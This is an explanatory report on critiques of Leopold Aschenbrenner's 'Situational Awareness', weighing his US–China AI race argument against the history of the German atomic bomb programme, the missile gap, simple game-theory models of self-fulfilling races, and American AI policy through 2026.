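# The German bomb analogy and the race framing in critiques of Situational Awareness

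## Aschenbrenner's case for staying ahead of China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence, on June 4, 2024. He argues that AI far beyond human ability could arrive before 2030, that the country with a clear lead in it will be able to defeat any rival, and that the United States must therefore stay well ahead of China. He draws throughout on the making of the atomic bomb. His critics use the same history to argue against him, and much of the dispute is about whether governments should treat AI as a race at all.

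Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19. At OpenAI he was on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 over an alleged leak, an accusation he rejects. In the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released the same day as the essays, Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as the founder of a new investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. The firm bets that the technology forecast in the essays will arrive.

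In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the work of a skilled remote worker, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its makers intend, without loss of human control. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side must win.

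### From AGI to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the forecast, in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He reaches the date by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used for the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. For the four years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, he expects two to three orders of magnitude from bigger computers and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for the total is five, a factor of 100,000. That is roughly the same as the increase from GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely string sentences together, to GPT-4.

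Aschenbrenner also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, memory and time to think so that a chatbot becomes more like a colleague. He concedes that the error bars are large. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and progress could stall if they found no substitute. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter objected that the forecast depends on assumptions that need closer examination.

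AGI matters to the argument mainly because it could do AI research and so lead to superintelligence. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 AI companies will have tens of millions of advanced chips, enough to produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, this output equals that of nearly 200 million people working day and night. Half the chips would have to run experiments, which leaves the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024.

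Aschenbrenner estimates that a million times more research effort would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, because experiments also need computing power, which would not grow at the same rate. A decade of algorithmic progress would then fit into a year, and superintelligence would follow by about the end of the 2020s. In his slower version, some parts of the research job remain hard to automate for a while, which delays the outcome by only a year or two.

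*Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to defeat any rival, including nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence produces a century of military advances in less than a decade, each calendar year of lead equals more than ten years of technology, and a lead of two or three years would reproduce the gap of 1991. Aschenbrenner therefore estimates that a lead of one to three years could decide a war.

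Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons would not save the weaker side. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of only months might be enough, because it could mean having systems far better than a rival's roughly human-level ones. The first superintelligences might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking alone. This is the most speculative part of the case. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down, and he lists conceivable technologies for defeating the nuclear deterrent without estimating how long each would take to build and deploy.

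### China as the expected rival

Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that American laboratories were well ahead of Chinese ones. He thought China could still compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Theft worried him more. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and a spy who copied the weights of an automated AI researcher would give China what it needed to start its own intelligence explosion. The methods for building such a model are also easy to steal, since he thought someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's phone call. In its chapter on laboratory security, *Situational Awareness* warns that American companies would leak the main breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months.

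Aschenbrenner argues that a Chinese victory would be so bad because of what a dictatorship could do with superintelligence at home as well as abroad. Coups and popular revolts have threatened every past dictator, but obedient robot soldiers and police would remove both threats, and a ruler could stay in power permanently. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the CCP intends. He bases his argument on the regime's record and on how such power would tempt anyone who held it.

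Aschenbrenner's claim that China will race for superintelligence is conditional, and he does not say that it was already doing so in 2024. He calls it a "saving grace" that the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that its leaders were not yet convinced that AGI was near and would decide national power. They had therefore not yet put their most extreme efforts into espionage. He allows that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to its rule and stifle it with regulation. But he would not count on either, and he wants the United States to "operate under the assumption" that it will face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". The events he expects to rouse Washington, such as the automation of software engineering and companies worth ten trillion dollars, would be just as visible from Beijing.

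Aschenbrenner's Chinese race is a planning assumption, like a defence ministry's about a possible enemy, so evidence that China was not racing in 2024 does not refute it. He also has a reason for acting before there is proof, because securing model weights against a hostile state takes years, and a country that waited for signs of an all-out Chinese effort would start too late. But the assumption needs more support than the fact that it could come true, since the measures he bases on it are costly and hard to reverse.

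The tone of the series is often less careful than its reasoning. Its introduction, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, presents "an all-out race with the CCP" as the lucky outcome and war as the unlucky one, without stating the condition attached to the argument.

### The healthy lead and The Project

Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty between the United States and China as "fanciful". He thinks breakout would be too easy, since either country could leave the treaty and sprint for the banned capability before the other could respond. He hopes instead for a healthy American lead, long enough to slow down for safety. He puts this lead at one to two years in one chapter and about two years in another, and contrasts it with a lead of one or two months.

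Such a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. During the intelligence explosion, the leading country might need to stop for six months to make sure that its systems were under control, or to move a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but Aschenbrenner expects that one with a two-month lead would keep racing regardless of its safety test results. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on superintelligence and common safety rules.

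Aschenbrenner expects a government-led AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, which he calls The Project, to build and guard this lead. In the chapter of that name, he predicts that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also argues for it. He says that only a state can vet staff and protect data centres against foreign intelligence services, and that no chief executive should have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argues that competing companies would each be tempted to hurry, so an American lead over China would be useless for safety unless somebody could make them all slow down together.

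Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history and contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector. "Nationalisation" is a little too strong, since Aschenbrenner says that The Project need not mean literal nationalisation and expects something closer to the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The claim about scale is better supported. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, repeats his calculation that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 percent of American output at their peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. Trillions would be a far larger commitment.

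The atomic bomb supplies a precedent for nearly every step:

- **Foresight.** The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and could convince almost nobody. Aschenbrenner sees the same position in the few hundred people who, in his view, understand where AI is going.
- **Secrecy.** Szilard pressed his colleagues to keep fission research from Germany, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement on graphite. AI laboratories, Aschenbrenner argues, should guard their algorithms in the same spirit.
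- **The Project.** Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be as late and clumsy with AI, and then as forceful.
- **Escalation.** The hydrogen bomb multiplied the power of the first atomic bombs a thousandfold within seven years, which is his comparison for the step from AGI to superintelligence.
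- **Nonproliferation.** The United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on weapons, with American military power behind the bargain. Aschenbrenner wants the same for superintelligence and calls it the only approach "that's been shown to work".

In these comparisons, Nazi Germany represents China. Aschenbrenner likens the theft of model weights to the Nazis getting a copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

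### Mowshowitz's two readings

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the series in three posts in June 2024. The first collected quotations from it. The second, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, went through the Patel interview and called Aschenbrenner "a worthy opponent" but "dangerously wrong" about alignment. The third critiqued the argument claim by claim. Mowshowitz showed Aschenbrenner a draft, found their positions closer than he had thought, and distinguished two arguments that a reader could take from the essays.

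Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence is coming, that a close race to it between countries or companies would almost certainly end badly, and that a rival's victory would also be very bad. To avoid a close race, he wants the United States to bring its effort under some form of government control, stop the theft of its secrets, and build a lead that leaves room for caution and for bargaining from strength. He confirmed to Mowshowitz that he does not hold the cruder view that only the race matters. On that view, America should do everything in its power to win because the race is inevitable, America might lose it, and trying to win will not bring disaster on everyone.

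The essays partly support both readings. Aschenbrenner states flatly that "the United States must win", but he also warns that the greatest dangers come from a tight race. A critic can defeat the crude argument by showing that races are dangerous, but Aschenbrenner already agrees that they are. To rebut his actual position, a critic has to show that pursuing a lead would cause the close race he fears, that a lead would not provide safety, or that there is a better way to achieve safety.

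Mowshowitz thinks most of the argument depends on the technical forecast. If AI does not soon start speeding up its own development, it will still matter to the economy and to defence, but a lead of a year or two will not justify The Project. He gave roughly even odds that the trends would translate into abilities about as Aschenbrenner expected. Racing would also be unnecessary if superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, but Mowshowitz agrees with Aschenbrenner that it would.

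Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz disagree most sharply over alignment. Aschenbrenner regards it as an engineering problem that a few years' margin would probably solve, while Mowshowitz thinks it is so much harder that the plan would too often end in catastrophe for everyone. The case for The Project also assumes that China will make a deal only in the face of overwhelming American strength, and Mowshowitz is less willing to give up on a deal. If China is not seriously competing, the United States has a larger safety margin without The Project and can wait before taking drastic steps. Mowshowitz thinks the United States should tighten security at the laboratories whether or not the rest of the argument holds, and should also make it easier to get permits for new power plants and build many more of them.

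Critics of the race framing argue that the threat from China may be overstated, as the threat from the German bomb programme was. They also argue that calling AI development a race may help to start one, and that racing may leave too little time for alignment research and damage the trust that any agreement with China would require.

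## The German bomb programme and the case that China is overstated

The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never seriously tried. Some critics of Aschenbrenner take this as a warning that a country can spend heavily to win a race its rival has not entered.

### What Germany did

The fear was well founded in 1939. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many physicists considered Werner Heisenberg, who stayed in Germany, the best theorist of the time. The German army had what *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) calls the world's first military office for nuclear power. Germany had banned exports of uranium compounds and controlled the uranium mines of the Sudetenland. Many of the physicists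 who raised the alarm in America were Jewish refugees who knew the regime and the abilities of their former colleagues. One of them, Eugene Wigner, warned that Germany could have six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942.

The German programme stayed small. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people, spread over 22 institutes, and put the total cost at about two million dollars, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's. In December 1939 Heisenberg concluded that a bomb would need almost pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that nobody could yet separate in quantity. Two years later, with the war in Russia going badly, the army decided to concentrate on weapons research that would produce results within about nine months. It handed the uranium work to civilian bodies in 1942. That June, Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met the scientists and concluded that no bomb would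 be ready during the war. The scientists went on working towards a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Historians disagree about why Germany did so little. Popp and de Klerk argue that Heisenberg and the army deliberately avoided any success that might have led Nazi leaders to order a bomb. They present this as a new interpretation, and it relies heavily on inference from experiments the scientists did not do. Their finding that Germany did no work on plutonium or on the physics of a bomb is better supported.

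The Allies learned late in the war that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to one. In late 1943 they set up the Alsos mission, a British and American team that followed the advancing armies in search of German research. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached this conclusion in November 1944 after reading papers the team had found in Strasbourg.

The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after a British associate told him in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. No other scientist left for that reason, and officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him from telling colleagues why he was leaving. According to *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), General Leslie Groves, the project's military director, had already told scientific leaders around March 1944 that the bomb's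 true purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

### Belfield's argument and the missile gap

Two years before Aschenbrenner's essays, Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used this history in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) to warn people who work on AI risk. He feared that they would one day become convinced of an "AGI gap" and campaign for a crash programme against an opponent who was not racing. He argued that the American sprint to build the bomb was based on a mistake and, because Germany had no bomb to deter, mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

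Belfield's account of the German decision needs a correction. He writes that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, but Popp and de Klerk describe no decision by Hitler, only a judgement by Speer after the army had already withdrawn. Two of Belfield's three reasons for the choice, the years a bomb would take and the shortage of materials and labour, fit the other accounts. The third, that Heisenberg could not rule out setting the atmosphere on fire, comes from Speer's memoirs and is weaker. The main argument still holds, because Germany did give up the idea of a wartime bomb at about the time the American effort became serious.

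Belfield's estimate that the sprint brought the bomb forward by "perhaps a decade" is conjecture. He reasons that the US government would have struggled to justify the project's cost in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up quickly only because its spies had stolen American work. Both points are plausible, but he also has to assume that no other government would have started a large programme in the late 1940s, when every major power knew that fission was possible.

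His second case is the missile gap, the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. He relies on Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. In 1961 American intelligence found four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks the scare brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by about five years, though this is again a guess. The missile gap followed a similar "bomber gap". American analysts had predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own, but the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model that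 caused the alarm.

Belfield and Christian Ruhl made the case to officials in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022). They borrowed the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a military build-up that does not suit a country's actual security situation.

Six weeks after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, a writer using the name Deogin made the argument against him in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). Deogin cited Belfield and Ruhl and pointed to both the missile gap and the continuation of the Manhattan Project after the German effort had failed. Deogin concluded that a national security establishment can easily believe it is in a race when it is not, and would therefore be unlikely to use a healthy lead to slow down. Mowshowitz also alluded briefly to the missile gap in his response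 to Aschenbrenner.

### Aschenbrenner's graphite story

Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the same programme. At the end of the security chapter in Situational Awareness, he credits secrecy with helping to defeat the German effort. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water. The measurements Fermi withheld in the autumn of 1940 suggested graphite would work. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Germany chose heavy water, which it had to obtain from occupied Norway. According to Aschenbrenner, the Germans could not correct Bothe's error because they lacked Fermi's figures, and this "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

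Specialists have largely rejected this story. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe's figure for absorption was about 20 percent too high, because he and Fermi both used the wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Even after this correction, his graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite. The cause was boron, a strong neutron absorber that contaminated the coke German manufacturers used to make graphite. American manufacturers had found an exceptionally clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and needed its own for steel.

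The Germans also found the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported it in April 1941. The army's February 1942 review acknowledged the impurities but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who also thought that Bothe had measured correctly and that his graphite was impure.

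Popp and de Klerk are less sure that graphite was out of reach. They cite a 1980 calculation that a larger pile of the same graphite would have worked, and 1947 letters in which the manufacturer, Siemens, said it could have supplied purer graphite. Park and colleagues reply that the pile would have been impractically large, and that the purification Siemens probably had in mind does not remove boron. If Popp and de Klerk are right, Fermi's silence may have helped delay a German reactor, but it could not have doomed a German bomb project, because there was none.

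Two American physicists at Berkeley also published a more useful result, the discovery that pointed to plutonium, which is easier to extract than uranium-235. Secrecy was still incomplete at the time. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (*Physics Today*, 1976) dates the first concerted attempt at secrecy to the spring of 1939 and finds that it was not fairly complete until more than a year later. According to Popp and de Klerk, the journal with the Berkeley result reached Berlin by August 1940, and German scientists understood what the result meant but never tried to make plutonium.

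Aschenbrenner's advice to protect model weights can stand without this example, because a stolen AI model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it, whereas a measurement of graphite is of little use to a country without clean graphite. But secrecy has a drawback that his version leaves out. Belfield points out that the American government classified the 1961 missile estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth of the missile gap persist.

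### Was the fear a mistake?

Belfield's readers raised two objections that also apply to Deogin's use of the argument. One is that it relies on hindsight. In 1939 nobody could know that Germany would hold back, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been far worse than a wasted American programme. Belfield accepts this, and writes that the scientists were "arguably right" to join on the evidence they had. Later research also supports their decision. Popp and de Klerk estimate that a German plutonium bomb would have cost a small fraction of the two billion marks that Germany spent on rockets, and they cannot rule out that an early, determined effort would have produced a few bombs before the war ended.

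The case against continuing the Manhattan Project is much stronger than the case against starting it. By the end of 1944 the Allies had evidence that there was no German bomb, and almost nobody at Los Alamos acted on it. The United States also did not slow its missile programme after intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead. For AI, this suggests that a large government project might outlast the threat that justified it, even if starting it was sensible.

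The other objection is that Belfield chose cases in which governments overestimated their rivals, when governments have also underestimated them. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build a bomb, and it tested one on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield mentions this example, but he told a reader that he had written a cautionary tale and had not tried to establish which error is more common. His essay therefore cannot show that fears about China are probably exaggerated. The Soviet bomb also counts against Aschenbrenner's critics because espionage made it possible, and espionage is what he fears most from China.

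### Beijing's aims

The German and Soviet cases do not show which error Americans are now making about China. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports one answer about what the Chinese government wants and a different one about what Chinese companies can build.

The critics have the stronger argument so far about China's intent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, says it aims to build AGI, but this is the company's goal rather than a state project. Chinese spending on AI also remains far below American spending.

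Beijing's treatment of imported chips is better evidence of whether it is racing for AGI than its plans are. As Dubach recounts, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China in return for a 25 percent levy. A government in an all-out race for AGI would presumably have bought as many as it could. Instead, the Chinese government discouraged and delayed purchases, apparently to protect the market of Huawei, the country's main chip designer. This ordinary industrial policy slowed China's own AI companies.

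This does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AI as a source of power. Neither China nor the United States joined a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2026. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly, and American talk of a race might contribute to that. Aschenbrenner always expected them to take AGI seriously only late. But the all-out Chinese effort that he wanted Washington to assume was still not visible in December 2026, about a year before the end of the period in which he expected AGI.

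### Models, chips and theft

Chinese capability is harder to dismiss. By December 2026 the best AI models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest public American models. The true gap was somewhat larger, because the leading American laboratories had better models they had not released. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they kept their methods secret, and openly available models to fall well behind.

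The gap is smaller partly because methods spread without espionage. DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 after spending a fraction of what American laboratories spend, which Dubach takes as evidence that algorithms spread through published papers and reverse engineering. Developers can also use distillation, training their own models on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused Chinese developers of this, and Chinese laboratories have harvested millions of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. DeepSeek has also made real advances in model design, so distillation does not explain all Chinese progress. However, to the extent that Chinese companies depend on copying, they can stay close behind the Americans but cannot overtake them.

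Publicly known cases of outright theft have been less dramatic than Aschenbrenner predicted. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, an engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner had cited in 2024, of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Aschenbrenner expected the main breakthroughs to leak by June 2026, but by then no theft of a leading model's weights by the Chinese state had become public. This is only weak evidence that no such theft occurred, since a successful intelligence service would try to leave no trace.

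China is furthest behind in chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites and leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, a fourteenfold difference is hard to reconcile with a close contest in computing power.

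Aschenbrenner was half right about China's ability to build. As he expected, power has turned out to be a Chinese strength and an American bottleneck, but he gave too little weight to the scarcity of the chips that data centres also need. Situational Awareness estimated that American export controls raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. The shortage may ease. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. This is progress towards independence from Nvidia but does not prove it, because answering users' questions is less demanding than training a new model.

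In June 2024 Mowshowitz put the chance that any country would become a serious rival to the United States at 50 percent. The evidence since then does not settle the question, because the answer depends on what counts as a rival. China already qualifies if the test is the quality of released models, and the American lead is shorter than Aschenbrenner wants. But China looks much weaker in its ability to run an intelligence explosion, because it has much less computing power. If it stole the weights of an automated researcher, it could run far fewer copies than the Americans could, and test fewer of their ideas. Theft would still be dangerous, but it would not by itself erase the American advantage, as Aschenbrenner claims it would.

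### Where the analogy breaks down

The Allies misjudged Germany because they could not see its laboratories, but today anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, and satellite images show where large data centres are going up. Nobody in 2026 could mistake a country with no serious AI programme for a leading competitor, which is roughly the error Manhattan Project scientists made about Germany.

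Outsiders still have incomplete information. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government could also keep its best model secret. Belfield suggested watching for signs of a hidden sprint, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, unexplained government spending, or large concentrations of computing power. These signs are more useful than a model's test scores for judging intent, which is what the United States is now most likely to get wrong about China.

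The missile gap is the better comparison. The Soviet Union had tested a working intercontinental missile before the United States did, so the technology was real, but American analysts wrongly assumed that Moscow would build as many missiles as it could. China likewise has capable AI companies, but on present evidence its government has not ordered them to sprint. The comparison supports the critics' view of what Beijing is doing now, but it is less reassuring about the future, because the Soviet Union did begin a large missile build-up a few years after the gap had proved imaginary.

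## Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

If the Chinese government has not yet ordered a sprint to AGI, American words and actions may affect whether it ever does. Several early critics of Situational Awareness feared that forecasting an inevitable race could cause one, because the forecast would reach readers with the power to start it.

Mowshowitz wrote that "the race is a choice" and that thinking it inevitable would be a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he thought it reasonably likely that nobody would manage to avoid it if superintelligence came soon. Sam Harsimony, a critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, objected to treating AI as a contest over a fixed prize, since every country can gain from a new technology. Harsimony argued that a "solar arms race" would have brought less trade, more conflict and less clean energy. He cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre, author of *Debunking the AI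 arms-race theory*, and added that a competent CCP would certainly read the essays.

### Two routes from an essay to a race

The essays could alert Beijing directly, because their 165 pages explain what AGI would mean for national power. Aschenbrenner thought it lucky that Chinese leaders had not grasped this. When Patel asked about this risk, Aschenbrenner called it "a tough trade-off". He said that people were already taking AGI seriously, that democracies could not prepare without much wider public understanding, and that he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him.

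The essays could also help cause a race by persuading American officials that China will race whatever they do. Restraint would then look pointless to those officials, and China would have a real American effort to respond to. The political commentator Richard Hanania thinks Aschenbrenner's answer to Patel overlooks this possibility, which doesn't depend on Xi Jinping reading the series. Once American policymakers assume that AI is mainly a matter of national security, Hanania expects Chinese officials to assume the same, because they often take their ideas from the West. His examples are communism, the market reforms after Mao, and the one-child policy, which he traces to Western alarm about population growth.

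Hanania's main comparison is with biotechnology. China restricts genetic enhancement more tightly than the United States does, although American supporters of the technology used to warn that China would breed a cleverer population while Western scruples held everyone else back. When He Jiankui created the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania concludes that officials tend to copy what their peers elsewhere consider proper and seldom calculate what would make their country strongest. The case fits his theory but does not prove it, because he also describes Chinese officials as instinctively hostile to anything that seems unnatural, which could explain the prison sentence without any foreign influence.

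The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asked what the winner of an AGI race would do next. Gwern grants that the United States would probably win, because it is the only side racing. But winning would show every other government that AGI is possible, and China might have its own within a year. In that year the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and the mild ones would let China catch up. Gwern argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany had no bomb, because an American bomb was sure to make the Soviet Union want one.

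Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the healthy lead for safety and then make a deal. This works only if the lead grows after AGI, as he expects, so that a year is enough to make it decisive. Gwern assumes the gap would close.

### When beliefs decide the outcome

A small example shows when talk can cause a race. Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers in the table show the value of each outcome to the government that is choosing.

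| Own choice | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best for both sides, and being left behind is worst. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will too.

Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to the other side holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A government that puts *p* at 0.8 holds back, since restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If a year of speeches about an inevitable race lowers its estimate to 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. The government starts to race, although neither the technology nor the rival's intentions have changed. The rival sees this and has good reason to race as well,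 so the predicted race happens.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each government races whatever it believes about the other, so talk that only changes those beliefs makes no difference. The self-fulfilling prophecy therefore requires racing alone to be worth less than mutual restraint.

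The value of winning the race depends largely on whether the winner could control what it had built. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a description of the contest as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain by winning. Aschenbrenner thinks a careful winner would probably keep control. He could still prefer mutual restraint to victory if he expected the restraint to last, but he does not.

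Talk can also change what the outcomes seem worth. Aschenbrenner does this when he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If a reader in either capital lowers the value of being left behind from 0 to −2, restraint requires a *p* above 0.8 instead of 2/3. If the same reader raises the value of winning alone above 4, no reassurance from the other side will justify restraint. Describing the stakes may therefore do more to start a race than predicting what the rival will do. Aschenbrenner can reply that if his description is accurate, both governments will work it out eventually, and his essays only affect when they do.

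Talk of a race can also help to prevent one. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that war becomes less likely when both sides openly understand the strategic situation. This is plausible in an assurance game, because each side needs to learn that the other would also prefer to hold back.

### Treating the rival's choice as fixed

Mowshowitz traces part of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He thinks much of Situational Awareness follows causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its own action will cause. An American planner who reasons this way first estimates what China will do and then picks the best response. If the planner expects China to race, the United States races too. The planner never asks whether Chinese planners are reasoning the same way about the United States. If they are, the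 reasoning that both sides share produces the race.

Mowshowitz prefers functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding for everyone who uses the same method of reasoning. This can change the answer even in the prisoner's dilemma above, where winning alone is worth 5. Suppose each government thinks the other will reason its way to the same choice with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 4*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*. Restraint is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

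It is a lot to assume that Washington and Beijing reason alike, since they have different institutions, information and fears. But critics of the race framing do not need functional decision theory if the situation is an assurance game. In such a game, an ordinary causal reasoner also has grounds for caution, because what the United States says and does helps determine what China expects.

### American policy after the essays

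In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. According to Mateusz, two essays did the most to spread the case for racing that year: Situational Awareness and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The commission chose the same historical model as Aschenbrenner five months after he published, which is consistent with his having influenced it but does not show that he did. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

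American talk of an AI race is also older than the essays. Mateusz notes that the House Armed Services Committee recommended winning "the AI race" with China in 2020. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that regulation was not slowing China down. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that regulating American companies might let China move faster.

Under President Trump the race became official policy. A January 2025 order told officials to end the previous administration's rules on advanced AI. The White House then published a plan called "Winning the Race", which declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributed Washington's lack of interest in regulating AI to the contest with China. In January 2026 Defense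 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy, which held that moving too slowly had become a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) reports that in June of that year Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain.

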